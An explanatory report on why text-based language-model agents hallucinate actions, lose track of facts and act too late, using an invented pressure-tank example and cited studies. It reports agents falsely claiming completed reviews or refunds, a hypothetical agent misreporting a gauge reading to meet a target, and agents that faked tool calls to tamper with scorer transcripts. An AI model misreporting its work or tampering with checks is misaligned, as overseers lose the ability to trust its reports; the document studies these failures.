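# Hallucination, limited memory and delay in text-based language-model agents, and what they mean for safety-critical and time-limited use

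## How a language model acts through text

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. On its own it only writes, but developers can turn it into an *agent* by running it in a loop in which it receives an observation, chooses an action and observes the result, until the task ends. Such agents browse websites, repair software and direct simulated or real robots, and many of them perceive and act only through text. They act on things that are not there, lose track of what has happened, and respond after the situation has changed. These weaknesses matter wherever a wrong action can hurt someone or a right one can come too late.

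A language model acts on its environment through a *text interface*, a program that turns the state of the environment into text for the model and the model's text into actions. *LangSuit·E* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides one for simulated homes. It records the rooms, the objects and the agent's past actions, describes in English everything in the agent's view, accepts a fixed list of commands, and carries messages to other agents or to people.

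In this invented example, a closed tank holds gas, and its operators want to keep the pressure between 4 and 8 bar (one bar is roughly air pressure at sea level). The tank bursts at 12 bar. A gauge agent reads the pressure gauge. A valve agent operates a relief valve that lets gas out, and can set it to closed, a quarter open, half open, three quarters open or fully open. Each agent has access only to its own device, and they communicate only by messages.

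### Once round the loop

The loop begins with the state of the tank, including its pressure, temperature, valve position and seal wear. The interface turns this state into a line of text for the gauge agent, such as "pressure 8.4 bar". That line leaves out the temperature, the seal wear and how fast the pressure is rising, unless the engineer who wrote the interface included them. The engineer also chooses how to lay out the information. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for hallucination, presents the same simulated rooms as a structured list of objects, as a map drawn in typed characters, or as both, together with earlier observations.

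The new line joins the task instructions and the record of earlier steps in the *context window*, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. When the record grows too long for the window, some text must be left out. For their terminal tests, Liu and colleagues cut the middle out of the longest logs. At the tank, such a cut could remove the only record of a jammed valve. Developers can also keep notes, files or databases outside the model, called *external memory*, and fetch text from them into the window. A survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, lists failures of such memory, such as summaries that omit crucial details and searches that return outdated notes.

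The model writes its answer from the contents of the window, one small piece of text at a time. Lin and colleagues divide this work into making a plan, based on the agent's goal and its current picture of the situation, and turning that plan into an executable action. No step in the writing checks the words against the tank. Even if the window contains no figure for the rate of rise, the model can still write a sentence that gives one, and that sentence will look like any other.

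The interface then searches the answer for a command it recognises. In *LangSuit·E*, the commands include moving ahead by one step, turning by 90 degrees and picking up a named object. The interface discards any text that does not match a command. For example, if the valve agent writes that it will open the valve halfway provided that the pressure is still rising, the interface extracts the half-open setting and discards the condition.

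After the agent issues a command, the program that Jia and colleagues wrote checks whether the action is feasible, given for example the agent's reach and any obstacles, and returns the result as a sentence. Such feedback can leave out some of what the action changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which alters a computer's state but may produce no informative output. At the tank, the interface might truthfully return "command accepted" even though the valve sticks after a tenth of its travel and most of the gas stays where it is.

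A team of agents adds another conversion, because each agent also sends messages to its neighbours. The gauge agent may summarise a minute of readings as "pressure a bit high", and the valve agent then has only that phrase to work with. If the message is false, later decisions and messages may be based on it. *Error propagation* is the spread of a false statement from one step or agent to later ones that rely on it.

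### What the agent sees and what it takes to be true

An *observation* is the part of the environment's state that the interface shows the agent. Jia et al. and Lin et al. both describe the agent's interaction with the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choosing actions step by step without seeing the full state. In this model, each action moves the environment to a new state, and the agent receives an observation of only part of it.

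An agent in this position needs a *belief state*, a current picture of the environment that it carries from one step to the next. In the classical theory the belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each state that the environment could be in. A language-model agent rarely has anything so tidy. Its belief state is either implicit in the contents of its context window or written out as text, for instance "valve closed, pressure 8.4 bar and rising, last reading ten seconds old". In simplified notation, the update that Lin and colleagues give is

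$$b_{\text{new}} = U(b_{\text{old}},\ a,\ r,\ o,\ m)$$

where *b* is the belief state before and after the step, *a* the action just taken, *r* the feedback on that action, *o* the new observation, and *m* the external memory once the action and the observation have gone into it. *U* stands for the rule that combines them. In a language-model agent this is usually no explicit formula, only the model's processing of the text in front of it. The true state of the tank is not among the inputs and reaches the belief state only by way of observation and feedback. So the valve agent can update without any fault and still end up with a false picture, because the interface omitted something or because a message was wrong.

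### When an action counts as hallucinated

Researchers first used the word hallucination for machine translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Later, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, they extended it to summaries with unsupported content and then to fluent false statements generally. The word still has two meanings. A factuality hallucination contradicts facts about the world that a reader could verify, and a faithfulness hallucination departs from the input that the user supplied. An answer can be one without being the other. If the user supplies a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address, the answer is factually correct but contradicts the passage.

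Liu and colleagues want researchers to specify three things before calling anything a hallucination: a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model could see, and a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. For the tank, the reference world would be the tank itself, the visible part would be each agent's readings, messages and feedback, and the rule might be that a fresh gauge reading overrides the manual. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines hallucination more narrowly, as a confidently incorrect response, and puts expressed uncertainty in a separate class.

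When a language model acts as an agent, its hallucinations can appear in its actions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's action with its task instructions, the history of its actions and their results, and its current observation. A *hallucinated action* is one based on something that these do not support. For example, the valve agent might drain the tank for an inspection that its instructions never mention, treat the valve as open although its own record shows that the interface refused the command, or read a message that gives 6.4 bar and act as though the figure were 8.4. The second error is hard to spot from outside because the action looks sensible until someone checks the record. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which deals with teams of agents in industrial workflows, has a separate class for references to earlier results that never occurred, and notes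 that they can be detected only from the history of the run.

In a team of agents, it matters whether hallucination is measured against the world or against each agent's inputs. Suppose the gauge agent reads 8.4 bar but sends 6.4. Its message contradicts its own observation and is a hallucination by either standard. The valve agent, which has no other information, leaves the valve closed. Its belief about the tank is false, but its action is faithful to its inputs, which is the standard Zhang and colleagues use. Calling that action a hallucination would blame the wrong agent.

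The two groups also disagree about whether failing to follow instructions counts as hallucination. Zhang and colleagues include actions that violate the task's objective, whereas Liu and colleagues classify an agent that has correct beliefs but ignores its goal only as failing to follow instructions. The narrower definition seems preferable here, because an agent that ignores a goal it has stated correctly has not acted on anything unsupported, as it would have if it had invented the goal.

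### Mistakes, invalid actions, stale observations and lies

In a plain mistake, the agent has correct information but chooses the wrong action. The valve agent knows the pressure and the valve position, but opens the valve a quarter when only full opening would have stopped the rise. Such errors can come from ignorance of the equipment or from bad planning. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, which holds for most cases but not all. An agent that invents a reading of 8.5 bar when the pressure happens to be 8.5 bar opens the valve correctly by luck, but the action is still hallucinated because nothing supported it. Some errors fall between invention and bad planning. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on office software, distinguishes invented information presented as truth from faulty logic, unchecked guesses and forgetting a known state.

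An *invalid action* is one that the rules of the environment do not allow, whatever its cause. The tank's valve has five settings, so a command to open it by 60 percent is invalid, and the interface rejects it. The cause may be a wording error or a hallucination, as when the agent tries to open a second relief valve that does not exist. Many hallucinated actions are valid, however. If the agent opens the real valve because of a reading it invented, the interface carries out the command. The number of rejected commands therefore does not measure how often the agent hallucinates.

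A *stale observation* is information that was true when the agent read it but is no longer true when the action takes effect. The valve agent reads that the pressure is 8.4 bar and begins to write. Meanwhile, a technician opens a bypass, and the pressure drops to 4.2 bar. The relief valve then opens and takes the pressure below the permitted range. For agents that operate a computer screen, *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a stale action as one that was valid on the screen the agent observed but is invalid on the screen where it lands. Under this definition, a change in the screen, not the agent, makes the action invalid. "Stale memory" in *HalluWorld* is a different fault, in which the model has received the newer value in the terminal output but answers with the older one. An action based on the older value contradicts the agent's observations and counts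 as hallucinated.

An agent's false report is deliberate only if the agent had access to the correct value and gave the false one for a purpose. For example, the gauge agent might have 8.4 bar in its notes but report 7.4 because a shutdown would make it miss the production target in its instructions. Liu and colleagues describe something close to this, which they call incentive errors and distinguish from hallucination. In these errors, training or prompting leads a model to sound confident even where it may have registered its own uncertainty. The valve agent cannot tell a misreading from a lie, since both can produce the same message. An investigator would have to compare the message with the gauge agent's readings and notes, and even these may not show what the model was trying to do.

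### Delay, deadlines and harm

*Response latency* is the time from the observation to the model's complete answer. *Action age* is the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect, so it also includes any wait after the answer is ready. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot systems, draws the same distinction and calls the longer interval observation age. However, it ends that interval when the robot's controller receives the command and measures the delay of the moving parts separately.

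At the tank, the delays add up across the team. The gauge agent reads the pressure at noon and finishes its message 6 seconds later. The message takes 2 seconds to reach the valve agent, which takes 12 seconds to write its answer, and the valve takes another 3 seconds to open. The valve agent's response latency is 12 seconds, but the action age, counted from the gauge reading, is 23 seconds. A model that computes without interruption also cannot use anything that happens while it is computing. *Retriever* (2026) describes this constraint for robots, where an action that takes a time δ to compute cannot depend on any observation made less than δ before it.

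A test can reveal such delay only if it runs on a live clock, meaning that the environment keeps changing while the model computes, as in the games used in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). In a turn-based test, the environment waits for the model. A system on a live clock needs a *default action*, which is what it does when no answer has arrived in time. In those games, the environment moves on without a move from the agent. The tank's engineers must choose a default in advance, for example leaving the valve where it is or having it open automatically. They could also replace the written answer with the output of a *decision model*, a fast model that scores a given list of choices. The five valve settings would work well as that list.

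A task is *safety-critical* if an error in it can injure people or cause serious damage that is hard to reverse. It is *time-limited* if a correct answer loses its value after a deadline. Neither property implies the other. Planning next month's radiotherapy is safety-critical but leaves time for checking, while bidding in an online auction is time-limited but endangers nobody. Work on the tank is both safety-critical and time-limited.

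Deadlines differ in what happens when an agent misses them. If the pressure is 8.4 bar and rises by 0.1 bar a second, the tank bursts after 36 seconds, and opening the valve after that is useless. Engineers call this a hard deadline, which means the action loses all its value at a single moment. Suppose instead that the pressure levels off at 9 bar and gas leaks through a seal while it stays at that level. More gas escapes with each second of delay, but opening the valve late still saves the rest. This is a soft deadline, because the action loses its value gradually.

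The average delay is a poor guide to whether a system will meet a hard deadline. *Physical AI* requires the probability of missing the deadline to stay below a rate that the designers have agreed to tolerate. A deadline is missed when the whole path from sensor to moving part takes longer than the physical process allows. An action age of 23 seconds leaves the tank 13 seconds to spare, but if one answer in fifty takes a minute, the tank will burst when that answer is the one it depends on.

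## Acting on things that are not there

An agent can take a hallucinated action even when its context window holds all the information it needs. The causes are partly in how developers train and test language models and partly in what happens once the model works as an agent.

### Why models guess

Developers first pretrain a language model to imitate a very large body of text, then adjust it in post-training to give more useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces false statements and that current post-training encourages models to keep making them.

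For pretraining, they compare writing a text with the easier task of judging whether a text is valid. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half random errors. Any language model can sort this pile, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

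Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements it wrongly sorts as valid or erroneous. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after pretraining. For example, each person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the model sorts 10 percent of birthday statements wrongly and δ is 0.01, at least about 19 percent of the birthdays it writes will be wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

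Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it does not know. Tuning models to do well on such tests therefore teaches them to guess. People who rate answers also often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and models trained on those ratings learn to sound confident. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

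An agent often has the fact it needs in its input and doesn't have to recall it. Models get such facts wrong too. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word contains one.

### From a guess to an action

An agent's guess often follows a familiar pattern instead of the text on the page. In simulated office software, Zhang and colleagues watched an agent running on GPT-4o try to sort a list of incidents by a column named "Company eye". A program had made up that name from random words, and no such column existed. The page had a column named "Company", which the agent selected as though it were "Company eye". The agent did not use its command for reporting that a task was impossible. Another agent, looking for a column named "Heavy shoulder", clicked on a numbered element and noted that it was assuming the number was the right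 one.

Agents can also invent facts when someone asks them a question. In a simulated software company, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the chief technology officer, played by another language model, to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. She asked how long the inspection would last. The agent replied that it would take one to two weeks, though nothing in its context gave a duration. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for open-ended chat causes this by encouraging models to fill gaps with something plausible, but they did not test this explanation.

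An agent may also assume that its last action worked. In the same simulated company, an agent had to tell two employees, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, that their passwords were invalid. It wrote to Mike first. To reach Mark, it needed to click a button and then type his username, but it put the username inside the click command, and the page stayed on Mike's chat. This was a plain mistake, caused by unfamiliarity with the interface. The agent then sent Mark's password to Mike, as if it had reached Mark. This second action was hallucinated, because the latest observation still showed Mike's chat. If Mike replies with a new password for himself, the agent may take it for Mark's and set the same password on both accounts.

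### How often agents do this

To measure such behaviour, Zhang and colleagues built MIRAGE-Bench from six existing test environments, including ones for web browsing, office work and software repair. They sort hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the instructions, the history or the current observation. Agents behave differently from run to run, so the same hallucination is hard to reproduce. The researchers therefore let agents work until they reached a situation likely to cause one, checked that the context contained enough information for a correct decision, and saved the whole context. They then gave it to each model and asked only for the next action. They also used a language model, o4-mini, to create more test cases by changing a small part of the saved text, such as the question a colleague asks.

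The judge is also o4-mini. It reads the agent's stated reasoning and its action, and gives 2 points for a faithful response, 1 for an incomplete one (for example, scrolling on to look for a missing field) and 0 for a hallucinated one. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that score 0. The table gives the range across eleven models. It omits two DeepSeek models because they could not process some of the longer saved moments.

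| Risk setting | What the agent faces | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope query | A colleague asks something the agent has no information about | 32.3% | 49.6% |
| Unexpected transition | The last action had no effect | 20.5% | 56.4% |
| Unachievable goal | The task needs a field, product or permission that is missing | 41.2% | 65.0% |
| Ill-specified instructions | The user includes a plausible but wrong explanation | 20.3% | 49.3% |
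| Flawed history, repetitive | The agent has been repeating an action | 22.7% | 59.1% |
| Flawed history, erroneous | Feedback has already marked an earlier action as an error | 18.5% | 40.4% |
| Pop-up | An advertisement or update notice appears | 0.0% | 15.0% |

Over all settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest hallucination rate of the eleven models, at 29.0 percent, and Llama-3.1-70B had the highest, at 44.2 percent. Size and price made little difference. The freely available Qwen2.5-32B, at 32.4 percent, did about as well as GPT-4o, at 33.9 percent. Pop-ups rarely distracted any of the models. They distracted the Claude models more often than weaker models, perhaps because the weaker ones missed text at the end of a long page.

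These rates do not measure how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary work, because the researchers chose moments where hallucination was likely. The models are also old. The scoring counts some behaviour that this report's narrower definition excludes. An agent gets a zero if it silently skips the impossible part of its instructions or gives up at the first obstacle, although in neither case has it necessarily acted on anything invented. The summaries of repeated runs are inconsistent. One puts GPT-4o's overall rate at 30.2 percent and another at 41.5 percent, and the rates for the separate settings fit the lower figure.

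In one case from the setting with ill-specified instructions, a user reported a bug in a scoring function and blamed it on a particular label in the data. The function was actually ignoring the user's choice of labels altogether. The agent followed the user's diagnosis and wrote a special rule for that label. The instructions supported this fix, but the code contradicted it. Whether to call the fix a hallucination depends on which source should take precedence, and for a software repair it is reasonable to choose the code.

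### False reports of finished work

Reporting that work is done is also an action, and somebody may rely on the report without checking it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The models had to review sets of files and describe how they had scoped the review. One task was a security audit of a billing service. Each set fitted into the context window, so a lack of space could not explain skipped files. A program then checked each run's log to see which files had reached the agent, counting a file if even one line found in no other file appeared there.

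Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap, and in only 19.6 percent did it admit it. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent misled its user ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file.

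Such a false claim contradicts the agent's own history, so it fits the definition of a hallucinated action. The log is not enough to tell whether the model lost track of what it had read or learned in training that claiming completion earns a reward. Smyth and colleagues think the second explanation is possible but did not test it. They also made the tasks demanding because agents did not reliably misreport on simpler ones, so the rates cannot be assumed to hold for agent work in general. For real use, they cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This percentage is a share of the episodes found, not of all sessions.

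Agents also make false reports in other kinds of work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs by eight models in simulated customer service. In 35.6 percent of them, the agent finished by claiming success, for instance by announcing a refund that was not in the database. The share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. *From Language to Action* (2026) compares models' assessments of their own success in controlling simulated robots with the state of the simulator, and finds cases where a model rated a failure as a success.

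Recent counts of invented tool calls are harder to find. A tool call is a command an agent gives to use an outside program, such as a search engine or a database. Smyth and colleagues cite one count from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR investigated the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. But those agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and were trying out ways to tamper with them, so the fakes look more like deception than hallucination.

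### Whether reasoning training helps

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but the evidence is mixed on whether this helps them notice that a button is missing. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that models hallucinated more in their use of tools when they had been trained to reason by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. This was true even when the training consisted only of mathematics problems that involved no tools.

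In MIRAGE-Bench, by contrast, DeepSeek-reasoner hallucinated less overall than the related DeepSeek-chat, which does not reason at length (25.7 percent of cases against 36.2 percent), though neither model completed the whole test. The gap was widest when the user had included a wrong explanation, at 5.3 percent against 41.5 percent. When the page showed that the goal was impossible, the rates were 34.8 and 60.0 percent. But when a colleague asked something that nothing on the page could answer, the reasoning model did worse, at 42.8 percent against 26.6 percent.

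Advani looked at the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the most false successes. In those runs, the model did not check the database. It inferred that the action should have worked and reported to the customer that it had. Reasoning may help when the model can see contrary evidence, but do harm when that evidence is missing and the model infers what happened instead. This explanation would fit the results, but none of the studies was designed to test it. General ability does not seem to be enough to prevent false reports either, since in the file reviews the more capable models of the Claude and GPT families misled users about incomplete work as often as the less capable ones.

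### How far to trust a model as judge

A language model, o4-mini, labelled the actions in MIRAGE-Bench, so its errors affect the reported hallucination rates. On a sample of 160 actions, it gave the same score as human annotators 75.6 percent of the time and recognised 78.9 percent of the actions that the humans considered hallucinated. When the researchers let its answers vary at random, it repeated its original scores 84.9 percent of the time in one run and 81.9 percent in another. With errors of this size, the 1.5-point gap between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B is too small to show a real difference between the models. The difference in rates between pop-ups and impossible goals is far too large for these errors to explain.

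That judge also had an easy task, because its instructions described the trap, which somebody investigating a real failure would first have to find. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on this using 693 runs, averaging 7.6 steps, of which 443 had ended in a wrong answer. The models had to name the responsible step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 41.1 percent, while GPT-5 reached 32.7 percent and random choice would have reached 8.7 percent. When the error lay in the use of a tool, such as a wrong argument or a missing call, the five commercial models averaged 11.6 percent.

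GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3 percent on runs of up to five steps to 23.9 percent on runs of eleven or more. Showing it the run one step at a time raised its overall accuracy to 42.7 percent but took more than three times as much text. These numbers may not be the limit of what models can do, because Liu and colleagues had removed every run on which four judge models agreed, leaving unusually difficult ones, and their human annotators at first agreed on the step in only 77.9 percent of cases. AgentHallu also counts any plausible wrong answer as a hallucination, including a slip in arithmetic, so it tests how well models find errors in general.

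Confident language particularly misleads models used as judges. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones in customer service. Each judge's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges treated phrases such as "successfully updated" as evidence that the update had happened. A simple program trained on word patterns scored about 0.83. If staff reviewed the 10 percent of runs that each method rated most suspicious, they would catch 72 percent of the false successes with the program and 13 percent with the best judge. However, half of the program's alarms were false, and its score dropped to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline cases and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It had learned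 the wording of false reports in one type of business and, like the judges, could not check the database.

The work was divided better in the file reviews, where a program used the log to establish which files the agent had opened, and a model judged only what the agent's report claimed about them. Likewise, the tank's pressure should be taken from the recorded gauge reading, and a model might at most judge whether a message misstated it.

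### What the remedies can and cannot prevent

One remedy is to offer the agent a list of legal actions and reject anything else. The valve agent could then choose among five settings but could not open a nonexistent second relief valve. A list also rules out clicks on nonexistent buttons. It would not have prevented the "Company eye" error, because the "Company" column was on the page and selecting it was legal. Sending a message in Mike's open chat was also legal. In both cases the agent chose a legal action based on a false belief, which a list of actions does not correct. If none of the listed actions is right, the list can force the agent to take a wrong one, unless one of the options is to report a problem.

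Another remedy is to check the state of the environment after each action. A separate program should do this and block the next step if the expected change is absent. Showing the new state to the agent is not enough. In MIRAGE-Bench cases where the last action had no effect, models continued as if the page had changed 20.5 to 56.4 percent of the time, even though the unchanged page was visible to them. Before the agent sends a password, for example, the program can compare the name on the open chat with the intended recipient's name. At the tank, it can read the valve's actual position instead of relying on "command accepted".

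Advani's customer-service runs give some support for independent checks. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, 45 to 48 percent of failures were false successes. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state, the share was 3 percent, or 15 cases. Telecom is a single domain that differs from the others in other ways too, and Advani treats the link as a hypothesis. A check on results also misses actions based on invented readings. If the valve agent opens the valve because of such a reading, the valve opens as commanded and the check passes. To catch this, the program must also compare the agent's reading with the gauge's record before the valve moves, and each such check takes time.

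The remaining remedy is to let the agent say "I do not know". In the impossible tasks of MIRAGE-Bench agents already had that option, and the eleven models in the table still hallucinated in 41.2 to 65.0 percent of cases. An honest answer has to pay as well. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of the main tests to stop penalising it. Suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points while "I do not know" still scores zero. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains from guessing only if

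$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75 percent likely to be right. It is uncertain whether such incentives affect agents in the same way. OpenAI reported that training an earlier model, o3, on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure reduced its false claims. Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models, which came out later, misled users in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. This figure cannot show whether such training helped, because there is no version of the same models without it for comparison.

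Agents can also admit ignorance too often. Some of the agents that Zhang and colleagues observed gave up after one obstacle and told the user to do the job by hand, when another attempt might have worked. At the tank, if the agent only reports that it cannot read the pressure, the valve can stay closed while the pressure rises. The engineers therefore have to connect that report to an alarm and a default action.

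## Losing track of the task when memory is limited

Most of the agents described so far made mistakes even though they had the relevant facts. On a longer task, an agent can also lose facts it once had. Suppose the tank's relief valve jams a quarter open at nine in the morning, and the interface adds one line about it to the valve agent's record. By the next morning, that line may no longer influence what the agent does.

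### How a fact gets lost

The line about the jam can drop out of the context window, because the simplest design cuts the oldest text when the window is full. Language models measure text in *tokens*, which average about three quarters of an English word. If the interface adds a pressure reading every second and each reading takes 15 tokens, a day of readings comes to about 1.3 million tokens, more than a window of a million tokens can hold. Once the line is gone, nothing in the window shows that it is missing.

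An agent can also fail to use information that is still in its context window. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), agents tried to walk between rooms that had no connecting hallway and use tools they did not have, even though the map and the list of tools were in the prompt at every step. Li and colleagues attribute these errors to the distance between that information and the question at the end of the prompt.

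Many agents summarize old text to save space, and the summary can omit or distort details. If a valve stuck in the morning, for example, "valve trouble in the morning" omits the position at which it stuck, and "valve trouble fixed" reports a repair that never happened. An agent can also repeat an omission. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) quotes an analysis of a failed run in a simulated household, where an early lapse led the agent to omit from all its later notes which objects it had visited and what it had seen there.

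External memory can also fail. The agent may save a correct note about the jam but not update it after a technician frees the valve. It may search its notes and retrieve one about a different valve, or it may never search them at all. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that wrote a long summary into its notes every day but never retrieved one.

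### The bomb-disposal game

An early experiment by Li and colleagues shows how limited memory affects a team of agents. Three agents, Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, had to find five bombs in five connected rooms and defuse them by applying coloured wire cutters in the right order. Two bombs needed one cut, two needed two and one needed three. Each cut on a defused bomb was worth 10 points, so a perfect score was 90. Each agent carried cutters in two of the three colours, so it could need a teammate's help.

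In each round, an agent could move to an adjacent room, inspect a bomb to learn its colour sequence, or use a cutter. It saw the contents of its own room, the round number, the score, the result of its last action, and its teammates' locations and messages. If it tried something the rules did not allow, the interface returned an explanation. The game lasted at most 30 rounds.

The agents ran on the March 2023 version of either GPT-4 or the model then behind ChatGPT. They kept the rules and the last two rounds of history, up to a total of 4,096 tokens. An agent that inspected a bomb in round 3 therefore no longer had the result in round 6, unless someone had repeated it since.

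As a remedy, Li and colleagues had the agent keep a written belief state, a short text listing what it knew, such as the contents of the rooms and the bomb sequences. The agent updated this text after each observation. When Alpha inspected bomb 1, for instance, it changed that bomb's entry from "unknown" to "red". The updated text went into the history, and the agent copied the entry forward each round. The prompt showed the format with a sample but gave no rules for making updates.

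| Team | Mean score | Mean rounds | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with written belief state | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Trained policy | 90 | 11.0 | not given |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | not given |
| Random actions | 38 | 30.0 | not given |

Li and colleagues report that the written belief state reduced invalid actions by 50.7 percent and raised efficiency by 130 percent. Both figures follow from the table. Without the belief state, 28.2 percent of the GPT-4 agents' actions were invalid, and with it 13.9 percent were. Efficiency here means work done per round:

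$$\frac{28.2-13.9}{28.2} = 50.7\%, \qquad \frac{28.3}{12.3} - 1 = 130\%$$

The same change looks smaller when expressed in rounds, which fell by 57 percent.

### What the written belief state did

Li and colleagues describe the hallucinations in their game as actions that the rules allowed but that made no sense, such as searching for a bomb the team had already defused. They also saw agents claim to know the sequence of a bomb that nobody had inspected. They did not count these cases, so the drop in invalid actions does not show whether hallucinations became less common.

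Their table does give an indirect hint. If each of the three agents made one attempt per round, a GPT-4 team without the belief state used about 85 actions per mission, of which 61 were valid and 24 invalid. A team with the belief state used about 37, of which 32 were valid and 5 invalid. That is about 29 fewer valid actions and 19 fewer invalid ones. Both kinds of team defused every bomb, so many of the valid actions taken without the belief state achieved nothing. Some were probably searches based on false beliefs, and others may have been poor planning.

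The agents also answered questions about the game more accurately with the belief state. During the missions, Li and colleagues asked each agent what it knew, what a teammate knew, and what a teammate believed the agent knew. Human annotators with access to the full history marked the answers. Accuracy rose from 80.0 to 97.2 percent on the agent's own knowledge and from 60.0 to 80.1 percent on a teammate's. On the third and hardest type of question, it rose only from 64.3 to 69.4 percent.

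The reason the remedy worked is less clear. The written belief state carried facts past the two-round limit, put important facts closer to the question, and made the model write down its situation before acting. Any of these could have helped. An experiment that kept the whole history in the window, with and without the belief state, would have separated the first effect from the other two.

The experiment was also small, with three trials per condition, five rooms and five bombs. The gap of 16 rounds is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is far larger than the standard deviation between trials of 2.0 to 2.6 rounds. But three trials on a small map provide little evidence about rare failures or larger buildings. Li and colleagues write that they randomised the connections between rooms, but their published prompt describes one particular map, so the trials may have been more alike than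 randomisation suggests.

The comparison with the other methods shouldn't be read as a ranking either. The central planner had full information and directed all three agents, so its 6.0 rounds show what was possible with those advantages. GPT-4 came within 1.3 rounds of the trained policy, which is impressive because the policy had practised the game for 45 million steps and GPT-4 had been given only the rules. However, rounds vary in length, and writing out a belief state makes each one longer.

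### How errors add up

Long tasks are hard even for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, if the steps are independent and if a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. For an agent that is 99 percent reliable,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so it completes 100 steps in only 37 percent of attempts. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed with probability *s*:

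$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With *s* set at one half, an agent with 99 percent reliability can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9 percent about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets an agent complete a task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made of short questions, on which the best models differ by a point or two, can hide large differences on long tasks.

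The formula underestimates the chance of success when an agent can recover from its errors. In the bomb game, only 71.8 percent of the actions chosen by the GPT-4 team without a belief state were valid. Over 85 actions, the formula predicts almost no chance of success, yet the team defused all the bombs in every trial. An invalid action only used up a turn, because the interface explained the problem and the agent could try again. An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step, but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, would complete 100 steps about 90 percent of the time. At the tank, a wrong valve setting can be corrected as long as the pressure stays below 12 bar.

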